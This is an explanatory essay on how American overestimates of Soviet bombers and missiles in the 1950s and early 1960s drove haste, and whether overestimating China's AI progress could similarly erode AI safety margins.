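# Overestimating a Rival's Progress as a Cause of Haste, from the Bomber and Missile Gaps to AI

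## What is an overestimate of a rival, and how could it cause haste?

In December 1957, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to field its first few intercontinental ballistic missiles by mid-1959 and judged that it could have 500 two or at most three years later, according to the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). Greg Thielmann writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960.

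Americans called the supposed Soviet lead in missiles the "missile gap". A few years earlier, there had been a similar scare over long-range bombers, the "bomber gap". Both times, the United States enlarged its forces while believing figures that turned out to be wrong. A related worry has grown about artificial intelligence, especially since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that set off a sharp fall in American technology shares. Some writers now ask whether Americans overestimate China's progress in AI, and whether this leads them to hurry and skimp on safety.

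Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, compared the Cold War cases to AI well before DeepSeek's release, in the essay *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) and in a July 2022 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. He argues that able and well-meaning people twice helped push the United States to rush to build a terrible weapon, first the atomic bomb and then the long-range missile, when its rival was not rushing to build one. He warns that people who worry about AI could do the same out of fear of an "AGI gap" with China, and that the main result would be to bring forward a dangerous technology before anyone knew how to make it safe.

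AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can. Belfield uses "sprint" to mean something on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb, which took about 0.4% of national income in its peak year. He does not claim that mistaken sprints are common. He told one commenter that he wanted a memorable cautionary tale. He grants that the atomic scientists were arguably right to act as they did given what they knew, and that intelligence assessments have also underestimated rivals. The Bulletin article includes a similar caveat that not every sprint is mistaken and not every mistaken sprint is dangerous.

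Whether anything like this has happened with AI is hard to say as long as the single word "gap" covers so many different things.

### Missiles, models and estimates

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, can carry a nuclear warhead between the Soviet Union and the United States. In 1957 the agencies estimated that a missile with a range of about 5,500 nautical miles could reach every important American target from well-placed Soviet launch sites. A missile with a range of 3,800 nautical miles could hit the most distant targets only from the Chukotsk Peninsula, in the far north-east of Siberia.

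A National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE, is the agreed written judgement of the American intelligence agencies. In the 1950s those agencies included the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the intelligence staffs of the State Department and the armed services. An agency that disagreed put its dissent in a footnote, which could differ a good deal from the text. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers (US State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The head of Air Force intelligence disagreed and put the number at about 50.

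A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and test it. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the strongest American ones are closed. Americans can therefore download a published Chinese model and test how good it is, whereas US officials could not do this with a Soviet rocket.

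That advantage is limited. China also has models that it does not release, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief for *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that existing measures of its capability are often inaccurate. According to the AI expert Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin article, a country can also fake an advance in AI fairly easily, and others may then spend heavily to match something that does not exist.

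### Being wrong and exaggerating

An overestimate is a judgement of a rival's present or future capability that later evidence shows was too high. The analyst is not necessarily at fault, because someone can reason well from thin evidence and still overestimate. According to Belfield, the physicists who feared a German bomb did roughly that.

Threat inflation is different from an overestimate. It means presenting a danger, deliberately or not, as greater than the evidence available at the time warrants. A senator who has evidence of ten enemy missiles and talks about a hundred is inflating the threat, even if another ninety turn up later.

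The usual academic definition is narrower. Jane Cramer and A. Trevor Thrall, whom the Cato Institute cites in *High Anxiety*, describe an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* opens its discussion with the same wording, but admits that many scholars, including some of its contributors, find it imperfect. One difficulty is that the word "attempt" suggests the speaker knows the concern is excessive. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) on how politicians use threats, including the threat from China, distinguishes deliberate inflation from genuine emphasis of a threat, but in practice an outsider can seldom tell which is which. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* acknowledges that some who promote the idea of a race with China sincerely believe in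 it, while others want government contracts or lighter regulation. The broader definition can be applied without knowing the speaker's motives.

### What a rival has, could build and means to build

An estimate can cover what a rival has, what it could build or what it means to build, and it can be right about one and badly wrong about another. The 1957 missile estimate covers all three within a few pages. The agencies knew of four Soviet launches from a new test range, two of which had put satellites into orbit. They thought the Soviet Union could probably have factories, launch sites and crews ready fast enough for 100 missiles about a year after the first ones, and for 500 missiles one or two years after that. They also believed it would seek a "substantial" capability as rapidly as possible, and they had defined "substantial" as 500 missiles. A reader who combined these judgements about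 capacity and intent came away with a forecast of 500.

By September 1961 the agencies had changed their minds mainly about Soviet intentions. They now thought that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a small force of their first ICBM, which was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and to concentrate on a smaller successor. Such a decision is little evidence of whether Soviet industry could have built hundreds of the first type if ordered to. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, concluded that it could have built many more than it did. Belfield recounts that this shook Ellsberg, because a country with a plan of world conquest would presumably have built them.

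Analysts distinguish a possible estimate, which is what a rival could do at full effort, from a probable estimate, which is what it is likely to do. Thielmann attributes much of the missile gap to people who compared possible Soviet forces with planned American ones. He notes that the Defense Department began including probable figures in its estimates only in January 1960.

The same three questions apply to China. Testing its published models can partly show what it has. What it could build depends on chips, electricity, money and engineers. What it intends to build depends on the aims of its government and companies, which test scores don't measure. Rendall and colleagues are making a claim about intentions when they write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. One could accept that claim and still believe that Chinese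 models are very good.

### How the belief turns into haste

Haste here means moving sooner or faster than an actor would have if it had judged its rival correctly. A government that builds missiles quickly because its enemy really is doing the same may be making a mistake, but it is not acting in haste in this sense.

A safety margin is the time, testing and precautions kept between what a system can do and what its makers can handle safely. The Manhattan Project is an extreme example of a thin margin. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several of the project's scientists later blamed its lack of caution largely on wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress. Among the risks accepted, it cites the small chance that the first test explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The example does not show how much thicker the margin would have been with better intelligence.

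In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote about pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. He argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, a passage Zilan Qian quotes at the start of *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. On this reasoning, how long a laboratory will slow down depends on the lead it believes it has. Suppose that a laboratory is nine months ahead, thinks it is three months ahead, and needs six months to test a new system properly. If it refuses to let the rival catch up, it will stop testing after three months, even though it could have finished the tests and still been three months ahead.

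Lawmakers can act on the same belief even if no laboratory changes its plans. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a view, shared by both American parties, that the country must not lose the AI race and that regulation must therefore not hamper its ability to outcompete China. The margin lost in this case would be a testing requirement that Congress never wrote, which is hard to identify afterwards because there is no draft to find.

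It also matters whether a leader thinks it is ahead or behind. If it underestimates its lead but still believes it is ahead, the likely harm is that it will not pause when it could. If it thinks it is behind, it sees no lead that would let it pause, and it may start a crash program or accept a gamble it would have refused had it thought it was ahead. During the missile gap, the United States thought it was behind or soon would be, though by Ellsberg's account it had about forty ICBMs in 1961 and the Soviet Union had four. The present American worry about China looks more like the first case. Qian notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington speak of China as "catching up" or even as a possible winner. This is a reason to be careful in applying lessons from 1958 to AI, since a country that fears losing its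 lead may not behave like one that thinks it is behind.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* also distinguishes misjudging how close a race is from falsely believing that there is one. The fear of a German bomb was the second kind of error, at least after June 1942, when by Belfield's account Hitler decided against an atomic program. Intelligence on how fast a rival is moving will not correct the second error if nobody asks whether the rival is racing at all.

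### When an overestimate costs safety needlessly

An overestimate can sit in a file and do no harm. For it to have cost safety that a correct estimate would have preserved, four things must all be true:

1. The estimate was too high.
2. It changed a decision.
3. The decision reduced a safety margin.
4. A correct estimate would have left more room.

Each can fail while the others hold, or at least seem to hold. For example, a laboratory might believe its rival is a month behind and cut its testing to a month. If the rival releases an equally good model a month later, the laboratory's estimate was correct, even though testing suffered and perhaps it should have accepted second place.

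Now suppose that the rival is a foreign company a year behind, and the laboratory thinks the two are level. The laboratory cuts its testing short to meet an early release date, which it had already chosen because a competitor in the same city was about to launch. It overestimated the foreign company and its margin shrank, but the overestimate didn't cause the smaller margin. This is easy to miss because executives may well mention the foreign company when they explain the decision.

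The third condition fails when a government overestimates a foreign laboratory and bans the sale of advanced chips to it, while domestic laboratories go on testing for as long as before. The mistake may still be expensive. Something close to this happened in the argument over DeepSeek. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* mentions several analysts who took the company's success as a reason for tighter controls on China rather than a reason for the United States to speed up.

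For the fourth, imagine a laboratory planning a ten-week test that produces no useful result before the tenth week. It hears that its rival has caught up and drops the test, but the rival is actually two weeks behind. The overestimate led it to drop the test, but a laboratory determined to stay in front would have done the same if it had known the correct figure.

The last condition is the hardest to establish, because it concerns a decision that nobody made. Qian's essay suggests one way it could fail for AI. She asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make slowing down acceptable. No one had a clear answer, and the policies on offer implied that a larger lead is always better. If decision-makers think this way, correcting their estimate of China would not free any time for safety, because they would try to keep whatever lead they found they had.

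Belfield remarked to a commenter that the Americans received accurate information about Germany in 1944 and about the Soviet Union in 1961, but that neither correction stopped the arms build-up. A correct estimate in 1957 might still have helped. By 1961 the missile program had money, contractors and political backers, and Belfield thinks that stopping a sprint is probably harder than never starting one.

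## What did American intelligence get wrong about Soviet bombers and missiles?

### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s, American analysts seldom saw a new Soviet bomber unless the Soviet government flew it over Moscow. The M-4, a four-engined jet that Western forces called the Bison, first appeared at the May Day parade of 1954 and seemed nearly as capable as the American B-52. At a display the next year, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, apparently the same ten Bisons flew around the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought that at least 20 were in service and, allowing for aircraft under repair, that the Soviet Union might have up to 40.

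The story of the repeated flypast is plausible, but accounts of it conflict. The CIA account relies on the historian Lawrence Freedman and adds that the ten aircraft were probably all the Bisons then built. It places the display on Aviation Day on one page and on May Day on the next. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) gives Aviation Day, in July 1955. In a popular version, ten Bisons passed the stand, turned round out of sight and came back with eight more, so observers counted 28. That version requires 18 aircraft, so it cannot be right if only ten existed.

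Analysts had other reasons to raise their figures. In July 1955 the Soviets also showed three examples of a second heavy bomber, the propeller-driven Tu-95 or Bear, which appeared to be in series production too. A briefing held by the National Security Archive describes American intelligence as "at a loss" to explain why Moscow was building it when a jet bomber was already in production.

In 1954 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. Two years later they expected it to have about 800 heavy bombers of both types in operational units by mid-1960. But they warned in a March 1956 estimate that they could not say with confidence that the Soviet Union would have the forces they described, and that it might decide to concentrate on missiles instead, which it had done by the late 1950s at the latest.

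The shortfall was visible by May 1957. The previous year, the board that drafted the national estimates had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears for mid-1957. In the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), the board now thought Soviet units had 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, roughly a third of the projected total. It also doubted its forecast of 800 heavy bombers for 1960, but advised against correcting it at once. It wanted several more months of evidence on production and was reluctant to revise one part of the military forecast separately from the rest.

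In *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, the president's son compared the 1957 and 1958 forecasts for a White House colleague. In 1957 the agencies expected the Soviets to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960. The Army and the Joint Staff thought this too high, the Navy preferred the lower end, and the Air Force expected that many bombers alone, not counting tankers. By 1958 the forecast for 1960 had fallen to 100 to 200, from about 800 two years earlier.

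According to the CIA history, the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 Bears in long-range service. Those totals cover each aircraft's lifetime rather than 1960 alone, but they show that the forecast of 800 was at least four times the actual number.

Photographs had already cast doubt on the bomber gap in 1956. Between 20 June and 10 July the U-2, a high-flying American reconnaissance aircraft, made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers, but the flights covered nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* credits the U-2's pictures with ending the controversy. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* cautions, however, that the absence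 of Bisons at these bases did not by itself prove that the Soviets weren't producing them. The photographs gave little indication of how many bombers Soviet factories might build by 1960, and a year after the flights the national forecasts still ran to 400 or more.

American intelligence also considered whether Moscow was deceiving it. For the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), the agencies checked five of their most important estimates, including the one on heavy bombers, for signs of a hoax. They reasoned that the Soviet Union could gain from an overestimate, because the United States would strain its economy to match forces that did not exist or become too cautious in dealing with Moscow. They also thought that a hoax would normally have to be large and sustained to succeed, unless it fitted what analysts already believed. A few circuits by ten bombers could hardly have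 been enough by themselves to produce a forecast of 800.

### The missile gap

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, which American analysts called the SS-6. On 4 October it put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. That December, American intelligence agencies wrote that the missile's test program had an extremely high priority and might even be a crash program. According to the Arms Control Association, the CIA was then forecasting 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and Air Force intelligence was forecasting 500.

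Soviet missile tests soon fell behind the pace a crash program would have needed. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a formerly secret CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, describes a panel of engineers and officers under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. In November 1958 the panel expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test launches by the following July, but it had seen 15 when it met again in August 1959. It concluded that the Soviets were moving at a "deliberate" pace and could deploy only about ten missiles in the short term, but it still allowed for 400 to 500 by late 1962.

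That reasoning shaped the estimate NIE 11-8-59, which the agencies approved on 9 February 1960. For the first time they counted missiles on launchers, since a missile in a warehouse cannot take part in a first salvo. They still had no Soviet production figures, so they set the low end of their range at the output of one missile factory and the high end at the output of two. In the next estimate, that August, the agencies admitted that they had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were making ICBMs (State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate*).

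No one had found a Soviet missile base either. From February to April 1960, a working group of analysts from the armed services, the CIA and the National Security Agency reviewed the Air Force's list of suspected sites, considering about 95 places in all. The only site it could confirm was the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and it rated four more as possible. The NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981), a memoir by one of the agency's analysts, recalls that this finding plainly contradicted an estimate of 35 missiles on launchers by that summer.

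The disagreement then got worse. The August 1960 estimate included 36 dissenting footnotes and three different projections of the Soviet program, each with its own supporters.

The table below compares the main forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had in the middle of each year. Parkinson and Potter provide the actual numbers and the forecasts from February 1960, August 1960 and June 1961. The late 1957 forecasts and the CIA's from early 1960 come from the Arms Control Association, the 1958 forecast from Eisenhower's memorandum, and the September 1961 forecasts from the US State Department's text.

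| Date of estimate | Author | Year forecast | Number forecast | Real number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | CIA | 1960 | 100 | 4 |
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 1960 | 500 | 4 |
| 1958 | Agencies jointly | 1962 | 500 | 38 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | End of 1960 | 36 | 2 to 4 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | Mid-1961 | 100 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Agencies jointly | Mid-1960 | 35 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Agencies jointly | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
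| February 1960 | Agencies jointly | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 91 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | Mid-1963 | 640 | 91 |
| August 1960 | Director of the CIA | Mid-1963 | 400 | 91 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | Mid-1963 | 700 | 91 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | Mid-1963 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Agencies jointly | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | Mid-1961 | At least 120 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | Mid-1961 | "A few" | 4 |
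| September 1961 | Agencies jointly | September 1961 | 10–25 | About 4 |
| September 1961 | Agencies jointly | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | 91 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | Mid-1961 | About 50 | 4 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | Mid-1962 | About 100 | 38 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | Mid-1963 | About 250 | 91 |

The CIA figures for early 1960, which may come from a separate CIA projection, do not match the joint estimate of the same winter. In them, the Soviets reach 36 missiles about six months later than the joint estimate has them reaching 35, and have only 100 by mid-1961. The joint estimate is stronger evidence of what the government as a whole had agreed on.

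The agencies assumed that the first Soviet ICBMs would be ready for use on 1 January 1960, and the first one did go on duty that month. The Hyland panel also correctly worked out the SS-6's weight and the size of its warhead. The biggest error was overestimating how many missiles would follow the first few. After the agencies corrected it, they forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, and the actual figure was 91. The Air Force also lowered its estimate for mid-1961, from at least 120 launchers to about 50, but that was still far too high.

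### Two missiles or four

Sources differ on how many missiles the Soviets actually had. Thielmann gives two at the end of 1960, while Parkinson and Potter count four launchers in mid-1960 and still four a year later. Day also gives four in *Of myths and missiles*.

The dates cannot explain the difference, since the count of four comes earlier than the count of two. The two counts probably cover different sets of launchers. In September 1961 the agencies knew of two launch areas for the SS-6 at the Tyuratam test range, and they suspected a base at Plesetsk, in the north-west, with perhaps as few as two launchers. If each test area had one launcher and Plesetsk had two, the total would be four with the test range and two without it. This is a guess, because neither source gives its counting rule. Either method is defensible, since the Soviets could have fired a missile at the United States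 from the test range, though it was not a regular base. The choice makes little difference when the counts are compared with a forecast of 35 or 140, because both are far lower.

Ellsberg remembered the September 1961 estimate as putting the Soviet force at exactly four missiles, but the declassified text does not support this. The low end of the agencies' range was 10 launchers, which they said allowed for a token salvo from a few launchers at Tyuratam and one base, "perhaps Plesetsk". The number four appears only for Plesetsk, where the agencies thought there could be two launchers or "four or more". Censors have removed some words from that passage, but a total of four would still have been below the agencies' range. Ellsberg's number matches the later count of what the Soviets had, and he may have heard it in a briefing or confused the later count with the estimate.

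### What planes, satellites and a spy could show

The U-2 took detailed pictures, but only along its route. Its early flights were valuable. According to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a U-2 following a railway line photographed the Tyuratam range from a distance on 5 August 1957, three weeks before the Soviets announced their test. Another flew directly over the range two days after the announcement. But U-2s made only 24 flights over the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower stopped them for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, under pressure from Soviet protests and from advisers who hoped for arms control.

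This left large areas that nobody had photographed. Day writes that Air Force analysts and generals could always say the missing missiles were there. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2, which ended the flights. His route would have taken him over Plesetsk and over Yur'ya, where the Soviets were building a base for a newer missile. Parkinson and Potter believe his pictures would have shown launch facilities at both places and cast doubt on the premise of the estimates. If they are right, the shootdown delayed the correction of the estimates by about a year.

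Corona was the first American photographic reconnaissance satellite program. Its first successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together, but the pictures were much coarser than the U-2's and contained no direct evidence of deployed ICBMs. A mission in December gave the first satellite coverage of an ICBM site, and better photographs in June and July 1961 showed missile complexes under construction. Even with these, analysts could recognize a launch pad but could not always tell whether it was ready for use, and they did not firmly identify Plesetsk as an SS-6 base until 1962.

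Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, supplied information that photographs could not. He made contact with the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. A CIA report that May included his claim that the missile gap was a hoax. Penkovsky said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous ICBM force when it hardly existed. But he warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles because so much of its economy was working on them. He also supplied secret military documents on how the Soviet missile troops organized and trained.

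His report could not settle the matter alone, because he was a single source contradicting several years of official estimates. But it did weaken the assumption behind those estimates, that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 widely because they kept testing it. So did the accidental explosion of a new type of missile at Tyuratam on 24 October 1960, which killed or injured hundreds of people. The Soviet press never mentioned the explosion. American analysts pieced it together from the announcement that the commander of the missile forces had died in an "air crash", from unusual flights into the area, and from agents' reports over the following months. Test launches in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviets had a second-generation ICBM on the way.

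### Why the correction took so long

The estimate that ended the missile gap came thirteen months after the first Corona film and four months after the report of Penkovsky's claim. The difficulty, as Bird and Bird point out, was that the agencies had to prove a negative. One photograph of a missile base would have shown that bases existed, but to show that there were hardly any, analysts needed to look at every place where one might be.

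In June 1961 the agencies still could not tell whether the lack of known missile bases was due to poor coverage and good Soviet secrecy, or whether the Soviets had deployed very little. An earlier estimate by Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, had hinted at the second explanation. He reckoned that a force of 500 ICBMs on the forecast schedule would need up to half a million construction workers and many factories, and it was hard to believe that so much activity would leave no trace. But his argument relied on American experience, and the Air Force could reply that the United States was failing to collect the evidence.

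The NSA memoirist remembers a faster correction. His group finished a second review of the suspected sites just before the November 1960 election, and he thought a finding of no missile gap could have reached Kennedy around the inauguration. But the agencies still estimated 50 to 100 launchers in June 1961, so it is unlikely that they had agreed on that finding by the inauguration. Some analysts had probably reached it well before their chiefs would sign it.

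The agencies lowered their estimate in September 1961 after finding Soviet missile bases and learning what they looked like, although they claimed good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where ICBM bases were most likely. The US State Department's text describes three confirmed complexes under construction, with pairs of pads served by road. These closely resembled a new launch area at Tyuratam, which the analysts judged was designed for a smaller missile than the SS-6. The discovery lowered the estimate because the bases were unfinished and were for a missile still in testing. Analysts could also now rule out many suspected sites where the new photographs showed nothing similar.

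The agencies gave a range of 10 to 25 instead of a figure near four because they were still uncertain. The upper end allowed for a few SS-6 bases they had not found. The Air Force concluded from the same gaps in the evidence that the Soviet force was substantial. It argued that the first missile had been fit for deployment for more than 18 months, that its tests were continuing, and that the Soviets could have adapted the new pads to take it. It even cited aggressive Soviet foreign policy as evidence. According to Day, definitive proof that Siberia was not full of missiles came from a satellite mission in late 1961, after the national estimate had come down.

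### Why the Soviets built so few

The SS-6 was a reliable rocket, but it was hard to use as a weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds and burned a fuel mixture that had to be kept extremely cold and could not stay in the missile for long. It also needed massive launchers with their own railway lines. At Plesetsk, the agencies saw what looked like housing for 5,000 to 15,000 people at a site that might have had only two launchers. After firing one missile, a crew would have needed about 16 hours to prepare the next. These problems mattered little for launching satellites, and the SS-6 remained the main Soviet space booster. Its reliability in tests helped mislead the analysts, who took continued firings as a sign that the military wanted it in large numbers.

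The SS-6's successor, the SS-7, was smaller and used liquid fuel that could be stored. It needed far fewer support facilities, and crews could bring it by road to a simpler pad. The agencies inferred from the test record that the Soviets had decided in about 1958 to wait for a newer missile, because designers must already have been working on it that year to fly it in early 1961. If that inference is right, the Soviets made their choice at about the time American forecasts for the SS-6 were highest.

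The Soviet Union was meanwhile building a large force of shorter-range missiles. In September 1961 the agencies estimated that it had 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within reach of NATO countries in Europe. This was almost the same as their June estimate, and the new photographs made them more confident in it. So the same analysts, using much the same sources, had judged one Soviet missile program fairly well while greatly overestimating another.

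The Soviets may not have settled on a small force from the outset. The agencies thought the Soviets might have begun one or more SS-6 bases and then cancelled them. Parkinson and Potter mention a likely case at Polyarnyy Ural, in northern Russia, which the Hyland panel had identified in 1959 as the probable first operational site. Builders abandoned it that same year, for reasons Parkinson and Potter call "still obscure".

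## Why did the estimates run too high?

The estimators lacked good evidence of how many missiles the Soviets were making and deploying, and most of what they used in its place pushed the numbers up. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the national estimates, dictated a note to help the CIA's director brief Congress. The note is in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Kent was confident about Soviet missile tests because American monitors had picked up nearly every successful launch. But he called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and said he would have preferred to give no numbers at all. He felt he had to give them because the weapon was so dangerous.

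### What the Soviets could build

In 1959 Neil McElroy, then Secretary of Defense, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many long-range missiles as the United States. On 13 January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told a House subcommittee that earlier intelligence figures had dealt with what the Soviets could do in theory, and that he now had the first estimate of what they "probably will do" (House Appropriations Committee, *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1961*, 1960). McElroy's ratio had depended on the Soviets building everything they could, and Gates said McElroy had been careful to add that condition.

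Listeners easily missed this distinction. Minutes after this explanation, the subcommittee's chairman, George Mahon, told Gates that "you said last year the ratio would be 3 to 1". Gates's department later submitted a statement for the record repeating that the ratio had never been a prediction.

Some senators suspected that the administration had changed its method to make the gap disappear. At a hearing on 29 January, Lyndon Johnson asked why the "yardstick" had changed. According to Parkinson and Potter, CIA director Allen Dulles replied that the new estimate also rested on new evidence. Fifteen of the 21 successful long-range Soviet firings had taken place in 1959.

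The change of method removed only part of the error. The new "probable" forecast for mid-1961 was still at least 35 times the real number, so this confusion was not the only cause of the high estimates. A government preparing for the worst also needs to estimate what a rival could do at full effort, as long as it keeps that figure separate from the probable one. In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, asked for the largest possible Soviet force to be shown alongside the probable one.

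### Comparing a forecast with a plan

Mahon also read out a Washington Post report of McElroy's claim that the Russians would keep a three-to-one lead through the early 1960s if they built all the missiles they could and the United States built the number it planned. This compares the most one country could build with what the other intended to build. If two countries could each build 500 missiles and each planned to build 100, this method would lead both to conclude that they were going to be behind five to one.

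Newspapers made cruder comparisons. The NSA memoirist recalls reports in 1960 that the Soviets had hundreds of operational launchers and the United States had none. According to the Arms Control Association, the first American ICBM became ready for use in September 1959, and the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

Such comparisons made the estimates more alarming without raising them. Gates continued to make a milder version, comparing the probable Soviet program with American deployment plans. He told the House subcommittee that the Soviets might have a moderate lead in missiles, which would be greatest in 1962, but that the United States could still strike back after a surprise attack with all the Soviet missiles.

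### Assumptions in place of evidence

*Memorandum From Allen Dulles to Eisenhower* passed on a report from the Hyland panel, a group of outside missile experts. According to a footnote, there was no evidence "to support or deny" that the Soviets had ten missiles ready. The panel still judged from the test program that the Soviets would soon have ten, and that a total of 100 by late 1960 or later was reasonable.

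The estimators' rule was that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment, as one of them, Howard Stoertz, explained in a November 1968 talking paper for the CIA. The rule was sound while American cameras had missed so much of the Soviet Union, but it didn't help them estimate how many missiles were in the areas nobody had photographed.

American intelligence agencies forecast the size of the Soviet missile force by asking how many missiles the Soviets would need. Their reasoning appears in the United States Intelligence Board's estimate of February 1960, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. The agencies first calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 to cripple the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American long-range bombers. Only a crash program could produce that many,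 and the agencies saw no sign of one. They then assumed that the Soviets wanted a smaller force, still large enough to deter an attack or to strike first if they expected one. Their forecast of 140 to 200 missiles therefore depended heavily on American assumptions about what the Soviets wanted.

Most American analysts assumed that the Soviets wanted to be able to disarm the United States in a surprise attack, according to Fred Kaplan, a journalist and historian of nuclear strategy, who spoke in the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. When the expected bombers did not appear, analysts concluded that Moscow had switched to missiles, and by Kaplan's account they kept the same forecast of 500. (Bomber forecasts had varied a good deal, so the match may be partly coincidence.) When the missiles did not appear either, CIA analysts hesitated to lower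 their estimate below 40 or 50. A dozen missiles could not disarm the United States, so accepting that number would have meant rethinking Soviet aims. Another panelist, the historian Timothy Naftali, said that Soviet records opened since then show that Soviet leaders feared an American first strike and were not planning their own.

More staff would probably not have helped much. In February 1960 Roland Inlow of the CIA told Dulles that the equivalent of only 10 to 12 full-time analysts were studying Soviet ICBM deployment. He doubted that doubling or tripling that number would make much difference in the next year or two.

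### Khrushchev's boasts

On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs. Inlow's branch had found only limited new evidence that winter. Parkinson and Potter record that a paper Inlow and a colleague wrote in June still accepted as fact that mass production had begun.

Khrushchev also claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association, when his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said that the number of missiles was not so important and that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power".

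Naftali thinks Khrushchev bluffed because he knew he was behind and worried that the Americans would take advantage. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to spend more on consumer goods, cut his conventional forces and rely on strategic missiles that would take years to develop. He had to hide his weakness until the missiles were ready. He may also have known how well the bluff was working. The historian John Prados told the same audience at the JFK Library that the Soviets had recruited William Whalen, an American army officer on the Joint Chiefs' staff who had access to the national estimates. Prados did not say which estimates reached Moscow.

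The boasts probably did more to sustain the overestimate than to create it. The agencies forecast 500 missiles just after two real Soviet successes, the ICBM test and Sputnik, and more than a year before the claim about mass production.

### What the Air Force stood to gain

The Air Force usually gave the highest figures, but in February 1960 it differed from the other agencies mainly over the years after 1961. All the agencies thought it unlikely that the Soviets would have more than 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, and the Air Force's figure was 185. Its intelligence chief forecast 880 on launchers by mid-1964, because he believed that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not stop at a force that merely deterred.

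Kaplan explains, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, that a large Soviet force helped the Air Force's case for money in two ways. Every Soviet missile was another target, which called for more American bombers and missiles. Soviet missiles would also destroy many American bombers on the ground, so the Air Force could ask for more to replace them. SAC's intelligence officers went further than Air Force headquarters. One of them, George Keegan, gave briefings on Soviet missiles supposedly hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

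The Army and Navy had the opposite interest, since a small Soviet force would leave more of the budget for them. Many people in the CIA and the Air Force dismissed the Army and Navy's low estimates partly for this reason. Those estimates turned out to be the closest to the truth, so an agency's stake in its estimate is a poor guide to whether the estimate is right.

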